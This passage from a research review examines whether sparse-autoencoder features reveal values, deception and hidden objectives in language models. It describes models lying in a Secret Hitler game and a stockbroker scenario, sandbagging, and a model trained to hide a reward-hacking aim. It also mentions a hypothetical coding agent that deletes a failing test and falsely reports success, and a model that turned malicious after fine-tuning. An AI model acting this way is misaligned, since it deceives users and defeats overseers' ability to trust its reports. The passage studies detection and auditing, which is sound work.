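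Many of the features fit their moral categories well. For example, the care features in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct include several for atrocities and mass suffering. Others have a looser connection to morality, such as an authority feature for mentions of assistants, including assistant professors, and a fairness feature for the quality of evidence in studies. The paper also gives one feature as an example of emotional distress in one place and of organisational management in another. No feature received a confident loyalty label.

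For the steering experiments, the researchers used the second Moral Foundations Questionnaire, in which people rate statements from 1 to 5. They added a direction to one layer's activation at the last token of the prompt, and calculated the average rating from the probabilities the model gave to the five numbers. They tried seven strengths, from −20% to +20% of the typical length of an activation at that layer. With the difference-in-means directions, the score for the matching foundation rose roughly linearly with the strength in 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation.

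For the SAE version, the researchers added up the ten features closest to a foundation and steered along the sum. In 17 of 20 combinations, this had a stronger effect than the difference-in-means direction. The features can therefore influence the answers, even for loyalty, where none of them had a confident label. But the ten were chosen because they resembled a direction that already worked, and they were steered together, so the experiment doesn't show what any one of them does. The features also did more damage in one of the models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At the strongest settings, its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with at most 0.6 points for the difference-in-means directions.

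Another weakness of the main experiment is that it tracked only the score for the matching foundation, so a direction that made the model rate everything highly would have counted as a success. A further experiment partly rules this out. The researchers steered 14 models away from authority and towards care, then gave them a different questionnaire and corrected for any tendency to rate everything high or low. For example, psychologists would expect benevolence to go up and conformity to go down. Across six such scores in 14 models, 64 of 84 changes went in the expected direction. On a question about political views, only 4 of 14 changes did. This experiment used difference-in-means directions, so the SAE features have not had the same check.

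### A causal graph of 17 values

Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?*, wanted to predict which other values change when a model is steered towards one value. They studied two small models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama3-8B-IT, and 17 values from ValueBench, a collection of psychological questionnaires adapted for language models. Each model wrote a brief thought about each question, then answered yes or no. Its score for a value was the average over the relevant questions, from −1 to 1.

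The researchers needed scores that varied, so they changed the model's role and steered it with SAE features. They asked the model to play one of 100 invented people, each with a name, gender, job and personality type, or gave it no role. They also chose the 25 features most active on the words "your values" in the prompt, regardless of what they represented, and multiplied the strength of one at a time by 100 on those words. Combining the roles and features gave 2,525 sets of scores.

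The Peter-Clark algorithm, a standard statistical method, turned these scores into a graph. It starts with a link between every pair of values, then removes the link between any two that vary independently, either on their own or once some of the other values are taken into account. For example, if empathy and resilience were related only because both depend on understanding, the algorithm would remove the direct link between them. It then infers the direction of influence for the remaining links, as far as the pattern of dependence allows. For comparison, GPT-4o drew a graph based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of values, which arranges values in a circle with compatible ones side by side and conflicting ones opposite each other.

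The researchers then tested the graph on new roles and questions. Whenever steering changed one value, they checked which other values also changed. The table gives the share of those other values that changed.

| Model and method | Values that the graph predicted would change | Values that it predicted would not |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, role prompts | 69% | 56% |
| Gemma, SAE features | 57% | 51% |
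| Llama, role prompts | 57% | 47% |
| Llama, SAE features | 74% | 46% |

The graph's predictions were better than GPT-4o's in all four cases. With SAE steering, the graph was clearly informative on Llama, but on Gemma it barely separated the values that changed from those that didn't. This may be partly because any change in a score counted, regardless of size or direction.

Features changed fewer values than role prompts did. In Gemma, a feature changed 4.3 of the 17 values on average, while a role prompt changed 14.6. In Llama, the averages were 4.2 and 7.7. Kang and colleagues see this precision as the main advantage of SAEs. But the comparison favors features, since a model that plays a different person should differ in more than one value. The researchers also compared features with direct instructions to hold or reject a value. On Gemma, features were better than instructions at raising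 values and worse at lowering them, while on Llama the reverse was true.

Some side effects did not recur in the test. Feature 1312 in Gemma affected achievement. When the researchers amplified it, the model no longer agreed that it should continue until everything is perfect, and it approved of hanging around doing nothing. The researchers counted the roles in which the feature raised, lowered or did not change each value, and compared the counts in the original data with those in the test. The similarity was 0.96 for achievement, where 1 is a perfect match, but only 0.10 for social cynicism, so the feature's effect on social cynicism must have depended heavily on the role or the questions.

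It is also doubtful that the graph shows causes. The algorithm assumes that nothing outside the graph affects two values at once, but a role could easily do that. A model playing a nurse might score higher on both empathy and organisation without either value influencing the other. The tests on new roles would not reveal this mistake, because those roles would also raise both values.

Steering can have side effects even when it works properly. *Steering Geometry* (2026) compared steering methods against Schwartz's circle. When steering towards one value, the methods that reflected the circle better were also more consistent in strengthening compatible values and suppressing opposing ones. If a model's values are related in this way, a feature that changed only one of them would be suspicious.

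### What a strong push can create

The clamping experiments on Claude 3 Sonnet showed that a strong intervention on a feature can create behaviour that a model would not produce on its own. Kang and colleagues also used a strong intervention, multiplying the strength of features by 100.

*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) shows that steering one feature at one strength can be misleading. Its grid covers a range of strengths in both directions, and compares single features with groups of features and with random directions.

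One of their examples is a feature labeled "AI self-disclaimer" in the small model Qwen3-1.7B. It is most active on text such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". The researchers asked the model questions such as "Are you sentient?" while adding different amounts of the feature's direction. Activations at that layer typically have a length of about 1,577.

| Amount added | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
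|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3% | 73% | 88% | 34% | 0% |

Strengthening the feature made disclaimers disappear, which should not have happened if the label described the feature's effect. At +500, the model instead began to describe itself as deep in contemplation. Suppressing the feature also made disclaimers rarer, so a researcher who tested only suppression would have concluded that the label was right.

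Much of the contemplative text was also barely coherent. A standard check for degraded output flagged none of the answers at +500, but only 12 of 96 had normal variety and no repeated phrases, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. Suppressing a similar feature in Gemma-2-2B reduced disclaimers from 97% to 61% of answers and raised the share written in a collective "we" voice from 6% to 100%, and most of these answers were as coherent as normal ones. Such switches in voice without a loss of coherence may be uncommon, since a search through 50 features in Qwen found no others, although Qwen's output usually broke down before a switch could have appeared.

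Damage of this kind is common in steering. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), which covers many behaviours, steered models had an average coherence score of 49, against about 88 for models given an ordinary prompt. According to Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, Anthropic's follow-up to the Sonnet experiments found a "sweet spot" of moderate steering strengths, outside which the model became less capable. It also found that the text that activates a feature may not predict the effect of steering with it. Yu and colleagues guard against some of these problems by testing several modest strengths in both directions, so the steady increase they found in scores is more convincing than a single large effect would be.

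Steering one feature at a time can also miss an effect that appears when several are steered together. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen worked with three Qwen features whose labels are about philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder at the cosmos. Suppressing any one of them left a recipe for tomato soup intact. Suppressing all three sometimes produced text laid out like a recipe but with meaningless codes in place of the content. This happened in 7 of 72 answers across all prompts, compared with 6 of 2,400 for random directions that distorted the activations by a similar amount, and none of 360 for other groups of three features. The effect would have been hard to predict from the features' labels. An auditor who removes one suspicious feature and sees no change can't conclude that it was unimportant, because related features may have compensated.

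A feature may also do different things in different contexts. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) steered with 300 features in each of four models and measured their stability, which is how closely a feature's effect on next-token scores matches its average effect. A stability of 1 means a perfect match in every context. In a test on new text, selected groups of features averaged between 0.5 and 0.9 in two small, old models, GPT-2-small and Pythia-70M, but only about 0.2 in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. If this holds for value features, a feature's effect on a model's care score in a questionnaire may be a poor guide to its effect elsewhere.

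Duan mainly aimed to predict a feature's side effects without steering the model, using properties such as how close the feature's direction is to those of its neighbours. This partly worked. In Llama, the features predicted to do best disturbed other features about a quarter less, relative to the size of their effect, than those predicted to do worst (0.209 against 0.281), but they weren't significantly more stable. In Gemma, the difference in disturbance was tiny (0.433 against 0.450). The most useful properties also varied from model to model.

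### Do simpler methods steer better?

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared SAEs with simpler ways of steering and found them "not competitive". Their benchmark gives a model an everyday instruction and steers it to bring in an unrelated concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Another language model then rates the answer from 0 to 2 on whether it includes the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which punishes a low rating on any of them. Ratings of 1, 2 and 2 give

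3 / (1/1 + 1/2 + 1/2) = 1.5

and a single 0 makes the overall score 0. Steering so hard that the model ignores the instruction therefore doesn't pay.

The researchers tested 500 concepts at each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Asking the model to include the concept worked best, followed by fine-tuning. SAE features did worse than difference-in-means directions at steering and at detecting whether a concept appeared in a text. However, those directions had the advantage of 144 examples for each concept, half with it and half without, while the SAEs relied on automated labels.

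Those labels may be a large part of the problem. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) separates features that reflect the input from features that influence the output. Features with a strong influence on the output were much better for steering than those that mainly reflected the input, even when the input features looked relevant to the concept. Several later papers build on this. For example, *From Input to Output* (2026) describes features by both what activates them and what they do, and reports a 23% improvement over using every feature, though from an average score of only 0.14 out of 2.

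In the subtitle of *Steering LLMs?*, a paper from May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) claim that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines". They used the same scoring system on Gemma-2-9B but chose the features differently. They took posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites where users tag posts by topic, such as "baseball", and looked for features that were active on posts with a given tag and inactive on others. After removing features that seemed to have little effect on the output, they kept the 50 best matches on each site. They also tuned the strength for each feature separately, whereas by their account Wu and colleagues had used the same strength for all of them.

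With these changes, SAE steering performed almost as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains relatively few parameters, but still worse than prompting. In one example, the researchers activated a feature for alcohol and asked the model how to say "good evening" in French. Its response was "Bonsoir", with an added reminder to drink responsibly.

The comparison with LoRA is not quite fair, because Wu and colleagues scored LoRA on their original concepts rather than on tags such as "baseball". These tags are simpler than many automated labels, and prompting scored higher on them, so LoRA might have too. But easier concepts can't explain the whole result, because the gap between features and prompting mostly closed when Jørgensen and Hansen looked only at whether the concept appeared in the answer. The two papers are compatible if SAEs contain many features that steer well and automated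 labels are a poor way to find them. This may depend on the model or the SAE, since Jørgensen and Hansen could not steer Llama-3.1-8B well.

Removing the check on whether a feature affects the output made surprisingly little difference, so a label based only on what activates a feature was often a good guide to its effect. Labels can therefore be reliable when someone tests them against a large set of human tags. But these labels were for topics such as baseball or alcohol, and success meant that the model wrote about the topic. By that measure, a feature for charity could succeed without making the model more charitable.

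### Answers and choices

A model may not act on the values it states, just as people who say that fairness matters to them sometimes cheat. Yu and colleagues cite earlier work in which models' judgements of concrete cases did not match the abstract moral principles they endorsed. They list their reliance on a questionnaire as a limitation, and note that they did not thoroughly measure side effects that would matter in real use, such as changes in what the model refuses to do.

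Multiple-choice questions can also make a direction for an answer's letter look like a direction for its meaning. Suppose researchers find a direction for "acceptable" using questions where "acceptable" is always answer A. If steering still favours A after "acceptable" becomes answer B, the direction was for the letter. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) tests for this by changing how the answers are labelled. On NormBank, one of its datasets, the position of the original answer mattered more than its meaning under all five new arrangements. It also found that multiple-choice scores and free-form answers can lead to different conclusions about what steering does.

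This matters for the moral-foundations study because its scores depend on how likely the model is to produce the numbers 1 to 5. Its directions came from descriptions of scenes, not numbered answers, which makes the mistake less likely. Reversing the scale would be a simple check. Kang and colleagues have slightly better evidence because their models also wrote a thought before each answer. The thought and the answer disagreed in 15 to 20% of cases, about equally often with and without steering, so the features changed the thoughts as well as the final yes or no.

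Some studies come closer to testing choices, but without SAE features. *BACH-V* (2026) steers a model along directions from linear probes and measures how often the model picks each option in a described situation. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) derives its steering directions from advice about situations in which values conflict. Picking an option or giving advice is still different from acting, since a model could recommend honesty to a user but mislead a customer when that is the quickest way to finish a task.

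A convincing experiment on value features would test how a model behaves when it hasn't been asked about its values. If suppressing a fairness feature made a model divide a budget less evenly, grade students less consistently and favour one side in a negotiation, even though no prompt mentioned fairness, that would be good evidence that the feature influences its decisions. Neither of the two studies of value features ran a test like this. Researchers have gone further with lying, where they can compare a model's answers to a user with its output elsewhere.

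## Do deception features become active when a model deceives?

Researchers can test a deception feature by giving a model a reason to lie and checking whether the feature becomes active when the model lies. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) did this with a game, and most of the features whose labels mention deception or falsehood stayed inactive. Turning such features down did not stop the lies. But in another experiment, steering some of the same features changed how often a model's answers were true. It is also debatable whether a model that lies in a game is deceiving anyone.

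### Lying to win a game

The researchers adapted Secret Hitler, a party game in which most players are Liberals and a few are Fascists with a secret leader. In the adapted game, the Fascists win if their leader is elected president. Each model started from a ready-made transcript that runs up to the sixth round, where the model is the Fascist leader and a candidate, and two other players demand to know which side it is on. The rules forbid lying in speeches, but nobody enforces them and the new president can pardon a liar. The model may win if it claims to be a Liberal, and will probably lose if it tells the truth.

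All 38 models lied at least once, which is an easy threshold to meet because each model had between 2 and 30 trials. Grok 3 lied in only 2 of 10 trials, while GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 lied in every trial. All six models that played a version about snails and slugs also lied at least once, so politics was not the reason. In a version with teams called Truthers and Liars, Claude 3.7 Sonnet openly admitted to being on the Liars team.

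The researchers used a public Gemma 2 SAE with about 16,000 features and searched its automated labels for words such as "deception" and "manipulation". A feature for secrecy fired reliably during the lies. Four others were inactive in most of the lies: "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts". The same four were mostly inactive on a few transcripts from an earlier study in which an AI stockbroker lies to its managers.

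The paper does not give firing rates for these features or specify which tokens the researchers examined. An appendix describes two of the four silent features as "consistently flagged", which seems to conflict with the main text. The secrecy feature might fire just as reliably when the model is honest, because every player in this game has a secret role.

A simple control for this would be to make the model a Liberal and let it truthfully say "I am a Liberal", but the researchers did not report one. The words would be the same as in the lie, so a feature that fired only on the lie would be a serious candidate for a lie detector. It might still reflect only the role of Fascist leader, so it would need a second check.

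It isn't very surprising that the four features didn't activate. Their labels only describe the text that activates them, and "I am a Liberal" isn't about deception. A good lie looks like an honest statement, so a feature that reliably detects the topic of deception could still fail to activate on a lie. There are other possible explanations, such as feature absorption, where a more specific feature activates instead of the general one.

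### Turning the features down

DeLeeuw and colleagues also tried to stop the lies by steering. They used Llama 3.3 70B and a dashboard from the interpretability company Goodfire that adjusts features from −1 (full suppression) to +1 (full strength). In the snails and slugs version of the game, they tried over 100 features, including ones for deception, lying, scheming and identity. The model, which was the leader of the slugs, kept claiming to be a snail, both with the feature "tactical deception and misdirection methods" at −1 and with it at +1. But turning down a feature for bananas did stop the model from mentioning bananas.

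There were a few exceptions. Suppressing three features at once occasionally prevented the lie but also made the output barely coherent. Turning up a feature for "articles and linking words in formal declarations" produced guilty confessions that read like public apologies. Setting a feature for people falling for trickery to full strength made the model lie on prompts where it had otherwise been honest.

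The contrast with bananas fits the idea that these features represent topics. Removing a topic from a model's output is easy if there is a feature for it, but the model can lie about being a snail without writing about deception. Another possibility is that several features contribute to the lie and suppressing one is not enough, just as three Qwen features ruined a soup recipe only together. The researchers suggest that in some of the broken outputs, they may have suppressed something necessary for the lie along with the model's ability to play the game. A dashboard and a handful of trials are not enough to tell which explanation is right. The automated labels add to the uncertainty, because the search could only find features with a label related to deception.

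### Trading on a tip

The researchers had more success when they ignored the labels. They wrote 149 prompts by recombining phrases from the stockbroker study, in which a model that trades shares receives an illegal tip. They sorted the responses of a Llama 70B model into those that made the trade, those that found the trade but did not make it, and refusals, which were the majority. They compared each feature's average strength in the responses that made the trade with its average strength in the refusals. When they plotted the activity of all the features together, trades and refusals formed separate clusters. The clusters appeared with SAEs for both the 70B model and the smaller Llama 8B.

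The features of the smaller model had labels, and the paper lists four of the most discriminating ones:

- quantity fields in structured data
- securities market regulation
- financial trading transactions
- trade execution code patterns.

DeLeeuw and colleagues take these as a sign that the SAE captures ethical decision-making. A simpler explanation is that they reflect what the text is about. A response that places an order will usually contain a number of shares and a command to buy, while a refusal is more likely to mention the rules. A program that counted words could probably separate the two as well. The groups also appear to come from the 70B model's responses, so the 8B model's features may have been separating text that a different model wrote. If so, they can't reflect the process of deciding what to write.

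The three groups also leave out the deception. In the original study, the model deceives after it trades on the tip, when a manager asks how it decided on the trade. A better test would hold the topic fixed by comparing honest and false reports about the same trade.

### The same features in another experiment

Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, got large effects by steering deception features in the same model with the same SAE. One of their features was also "tactical deception and misdirection methods". They told the model to focus on its own act of focusing, then asked whether it was conscious. In each trial they steered two to four features together, chosen at random from a set concerned with deception and role-play. The model answered yes in 96% of 50 trials with the features suppressed, and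 in 16% with them amplified.

Berg and colleagues suggest that the features may govern honesty in general, in which case the model's usual denials of consciousness could be the role-play. That conclusion depends on the features being labeled accurately. The same pattern would appear if the features affected only how closely the model sticks to its learned disclaimers, not its honesty. The experiment also had no random features for comparison.

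To support their reading, the researchers repeated the steering on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. The average score was 0.44 with the features suppressed and 0.20 with them amplified. Suppression gave better scores in 28 of the 29 question categories they could compare.

This result is weaker than it looks. The paper gives no score for the model without steering, so suppression may not have made it more truthful. Amplification may have made it less truthful, or both interventions may have. Another language model graded the answers as "truthful" or "deceptive" without seeing the correct answers, and a wrong answer to a TruthfulQA question is usually a mistake rather than a lie. The reported t value of 6.76 is also too low, since 817 pairs of yes-or-no grades with these averages would give at least 8.5. The test may have used fewer questions, but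 the difference would still be too large to attribute to chance.

Steering may have mattered here and not in the game because the two studies applied it differently. Berg and colleagues combined several features and kept steering strengths between −0.6 and +0.6, a range in which the model's output is relatively stable. DeLeeuw and colleagues mostly moved one feature at a time to the end of the scale.

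The prompts also differed in how hard they pushed. The game prompt tells the model to play ruthlessly and that winning is its only concern. Suppose that steering shifts the log-odds of a true answer by a fixed amount. Going from 20% to 44% is a shift of

ln(0.44 / 0.56) − ln(0.20 / 0.80) ≈ 1.15

If the game makes a model lie 99% of the time, the same shift would lower that to about 97%, a change too small to notice in ten trials. These numbers are only an illustration, but they show how a feature can have a real effect on borderline answers and no visible effect on a lie that the prompt makes almost certain.

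Features can also change how often a model's answers are true without making it more honest. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to give wrong answers about whether factual statements were true. They ranked SAE features by how closely each one matched the direction of a linear probe for truth, and separately by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to it. Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both lists.

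Removing features that ranked highly on both lists changed 13 to 27% of the answers, depending on the number removed. Removing features that only the probe relied on changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. The gap was smaller, at 12.2% against 8.5%, when the researchers ranked the features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other.

In a test on 800 statements, 86 answers switched from "True" to "False" and 4 switched the other way. The model had been answering correctly 40% of the time despite its instructions, and this did not improve. The features had been pushing it towards the word "True", whether or not the statement was true. Berg and colleagues' features might affect TruthfulQA results in a similar way, for example by making the model more or less willing to contradict the question.

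### Do linear probes do better?

Researchers can also detect lies by training a linear probe on labelled examples, instead of relying on features whose labels mention deception. The probe can use either the model's raw activations or the strengths of the SAE features. Many hoped that probes on SAE features would work better on new kinds of examples, because a probe that uses a few meaningful features should be less able to pick up quirks of its training data than a probe on raw activations.

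Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (March 2025), though their task was to detect harmful requests, not deception. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The training data included several jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to comply with harmful requests. The harder test used different jailbreaks and text sources.

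An ordinary linear probe on Gemma 2 9B scored 1.0 on data like its training data and 0.999 on a harder test with new jailbreaks. The best single SAE feature could not fit even the training data. Probes that used around 20 SAE features were almost perfect on data like their training data but clearly worse on the new jailbreaks, which was the opposite of what the team had expected. Training the SAE further on conversations closed only about half of the gap with the linear probe.

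Part of the problem was that the SAE had lost information. When the team trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation, the score fell by only 0.002 on familiar data but by 0.048 on the new data. The team decided to give SAE research a lower priority. The team also mentions work by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour.

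Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran a much broader test, with 113 classification tasks that ranged from spotting front-page headlines to judging logical entailment. They tested whether adding SAE probes to five standard methods would improve results. For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data and scored it on separate test data. They picked an SAE probe for 14 tasks, which slightly lowered the average score. SAE probes brought no average benefit when examples were scarce, unbalanced or wrongly labelled. On eight tasks where the test data differed from the training data, for example in language, they often did worse than ordinary logistic regression. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the study, the researchers add that better reconstruction may not make an SAE more useful in practice.

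In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) made the comparison on lies, which neither of the two studies above examined. They used Gemma-2-27B and an SAE with about 131,000 features. They trained probes on 1,000 examples that included fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, and tested them on four other kinds of lie. The table gives AUROC for logistic regression. The last column is for a probe they trained on half of the test dataset, using the model's activations after a follow-up question about whether it had just been deceptive.

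| What the model lies about | Probe on activations | Probe on SAE features | Probe trained on the same kind of lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own identity, such as being human | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| Answers to questions on dangerous topics | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Whether it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 |

SAE features detected deception about as well as raw activations, but neither worked well, with scores near or below chance in three of the four rows. The last column suggests that the activations contain information about most of these lies, but a probe trained on other lies doesn't detect it reliably. In the bottom row, the probe scores below chance, which means it tends to rate honest answers as more deceptive than the lies. Moustafa and colleagues think the model represents these lies in the opposite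 way from ordinary fabrications. The probe may also have learned something unrelated to honesty, such as how cautious an answer sounds, since the lies in this row are denials of dangerous knowledge.

*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) reports a milder version of the same problem in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. An ordinary linear probe trained on role-played deception scored 0.706 and 0.874 on two datasets about insider trading and 0.606 on one about sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). Probes trained on the target datasets scored 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869. So the near-perfect result for harmful requests does not carry over to deception. A harmful request is present in the text, while a lie may depend on something the text doesn't contain.

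Yoo and Skapars also found some evidence that readable directions can help. They had a language model describe each of the 100 directions along which the activations varied most and judge whether it would carry over to new situations. Restricting a probe to the 19 best-rated directions raised its score from 0.706 to 0.881 on one of the insider-trading datasets, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging. These directions were not SAE features, but the same approach might work with SAE features.

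SAE features have helped researchers find mistakes in data. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues noticed that a feature that responded to question marks was one of the best at separating harmful from harmless requests, because only their harmless examples contained questions. They corrected the data before training their probes, and this fix probably made the linear probe look better than it would have otherwise. Kantamneni and colleagues, however, found similar flaws without an SAE by looking at the texts that an ordinary probe scored highest.

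### When is a false statement a deception?

All of these scores depend on correctly labelled examples. A model may make the same false statement by mistake, as part of a role or in an attempt to mislead. In their paper on evaluating deception detectors, Smith and colleagues find that the labels in several datasets are often doubtful.

One of their examples comes from MASK, a test of honesty. In this example, the model plays a secret service agent, and the President asks whether the documents are safe after a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro said they were, which MASK would count as dishonest, but it also described its own rigid posture and the adrenaline in its veins, as a novelist would. The researchers also asked several Google models whether such prompts were likely to come up in real use. The larger and newer models mostly answered no, and they judged prompts from real applications much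 more plausible. When asked who had probably written the MASK prompts, Gemini often answered that it was an AI safety researcher. These questions may have suggested to the models that the prompts were artificial, but Gemini described its posture and adrenaline without being asked anything of the kind.

A model may also say something false because it interprets the prompt as an instruction to do so. Moustafa and colleagues used Liars' Bench, a collection of datasets. In an early version of one of these datasets, a user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, says that the right answer will help build a bioweapon, and demands a single letter in reply. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so on purpose. Smith and colleagues doubt that a model trying to mislead the user would admit it like this. A later version of the dataset has a less heavy-handed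 prompt.

The prompt can change what the model treats as true. When a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, it was very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have this effect. If Gemini says it is Qwen after being told that it is, a dataset would record a lie, although the model may have no conflicting belief in that conversation. The lies about identity in the first row of the table come from a similar set-up.

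The Secret Agenda game has the same weakness. In its written reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro did identify its statement as false, noting that it was the Fascist leader and could lie because the system had no way to check. But the lie was a move in a game, like a bluff in poker, which people don't usually consider dishonest. The user who assigned the role knows what it is, so only fictional players are deceived. DeLeeuw and colleagues accept that, because of their prompt, they can't claim that models lie of their own accord.

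If the model was only playing a part, a feature specific to deceiving its real user should have stayed inactive. Role-play does not explain the inactivity of the features that DeLeeuw and colleagues examined, because their labels refer to deception and falsehood in general. Those features should also activate on fictional lies, unless they respond only to text that describes deception.

Smith and colleagues consider some ways around the problem. Researchers could try to detect any statement that the model believes to be false, whatever its purpose. Such examples are easier to produce, but researchers would still need to know what the model believes and decide whether fiction counts. They could instead call a response deceptive only if the model's written reasoning states a plan to deceive. That makes the labels more reliable, but every positive example would then contain an explicit plan.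 A feature that fires on talk of deceiving people would therefore score very well, yet it might miss a model that deceives without writing down its plan.

Models that act as well as talk may provide better evidence. If a coding agent deletes a failing test and then reports that all the tests passed, its actions contradict its words, so researchers don't have to infer its beliefs from conversation alone. The false report could still be a habit from training rather than an attempt to mislead the user.

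A model may not have a deception feature to find, even if the labels are good. Smith and colleagues describe an easy case in which a model has a feature that must fire whenever it deceives, either because the feature helps cause the deception or because it is a by-product. They expect instead that simpler kinds of deception, such as trained responses to a cue, each have their own mechanism. This would explain the poor results across different kinds of lie, but doubtful labels could also explain them.

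## Can features expose an objective that training put into a model?

Researchers can train a model to have a known hidden aim and then test whether people who don't know the aim can find it. SAE features have helped in some of these tests. In the best-known one, three of four teams found the aim, some of them using features. Researchers at OpenAI also used features to help explain why a model trained on bad car advice began to recommend robbing banks. But in a 2026 benchmark of 56 models with hidden behaviours, SAE features made little difference to an auditor's success, and several simpler tools did better. Even where features helped, they mostly pointed to a topic, a character or a set of documents, and the auditors needed other evidence to work out what the model was doing.

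### The auditing game

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to seek high scores from reward models, even where the scores were wrong. A reward model rates a chatbot's answers during training, as a substitute for human judgement. A chatbot with this aim tries to give answers that score well, whether or not they help the user.

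Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) describe three stages of training in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. They first trained the model on invented documents about 52 supposed flaws in reward models. According to these documents, for example, reward models rate recipes higher if they contain chocolate and penalise health advice that tells people to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to exploit the flaws, using examples and reinforcement learning. Finally, they trained it to keep its aim secret when someone tried to make it confess.

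A model that puts chocolate in every recipe may have a habit rather than an objective. To tell the two apart, the researchers trained the model to exploit some flaws but left out five others, which it had read about but had never been rewarded for exploiting. The replication, which used Llama 3.3 70B, also left out these five, and training on the other flaws made the model exploit them more often too.

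In another test, a news article described a new preference and attributed it either to reward models or to someone else, such as an academic reviewer. During training, the Claude model's tendency to favour the reward models' preferences over the others rose by 11 percentage points. The Llama model showed only a small difference, which could be due to chance. There is therefore reasonable evidence that the Claude model had an aim beyond its training examples, and weaker evidence that the Llama model did. All of this evidence comes from the models' behaviour rather than from features.

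*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams investigated the Claude model without knowing its aim, and three found it. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports that some teams used SAEs to identify the problem and trace it to the training data.

People can play this game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic therefore built AI agents to play it, described in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. A single agent found the aim in 13% of attempts, and combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. The most useful tools were interpretability and a search engine for the training data. In one run, the agent used interpretability to form the hypothesis that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed it by talking to the model. These success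 rates may be too high, because the researchers had also used the game to develop the agent. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* later used the same game to test a method that turns activations into text.

### A motive, or documents about a motive?

It is doubtful that the features revealed a motive, because searching the training data was so important to the audit. The SAE in the original audit was trained on the invented documents, so it probably had features for their subject matter. If one of these fires while the model adds chocolate to a recipe, an auditor learns that the chocolate has something to do with documents about reward models. An auditor with access to the training data can then find those documents and read a description of the aim. The feature doesn't contain that description, and if a model developed the same aim by itself, there might be no such documents to find.

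The replication avoided this advantage by using a public SAE that had not been trained on the documents. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues looked at the 20 features most active at the start of the model's answers. One of them, feature 30277, also fired when the model exploited a flaw by giving a country's population in brackets, using needless decimal places, recommending a film or urging the user to vote. It fired on the invented documents too. These behaviours have almost nothing in common except the reason the model learned them, so the researchers suggest that the model uses a shared mechanism for them.

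An auditor might not have noticed this, though, because in the ordinary Llama model the same feature fires mainly on chemistry and other technical text, and only sometimes on text about machine learning. The researchers already knew the flaws when they picked the feature out, and they say they're unsure whether finding it would have helped an auditing team. They report no steering experiments with it, so it may not help cause the behaviour. It also fires both when the model exploits a flaw and when it reads about one, so it can't show whether the model only represents the concept or also represents its own act as an instance of it, which are the first two claims on the four-claim scale.

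*43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession*, a forum post about the same Llama model, compares answers that hide the aim with answers that admit it. Some of the 43 features appear to come from the deceptive training, but others reflect language patterns the model already had. Confessions and denials also use different words, so the features may track wording rather than concealment. The comparison between trades and refusals in the stockbroker experiment has the same weakness.

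*Diff Mining* (2026) revealed more about this model without an SAE. It looks for the tokens whose scores differ most between a fine-tuned model and a reference. On the Llama copy, it found tokens related to at least a third of the 52 flaws, including "chocolate" and the programming language "Kotlin". Several of the top tokens were versions of "AI", which hints at what the flaws have in common.

### How bad advice made GPT-4o malicious

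OpenAI's experiments come closer to studying an objective that nobody planned. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on code with security flaws made it malicious in general, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI produced the same effect with bad advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, using 6,000 questions for each. When the model trained on bad car advice was asked for ten quick ways to make money, its first three suggestions were robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

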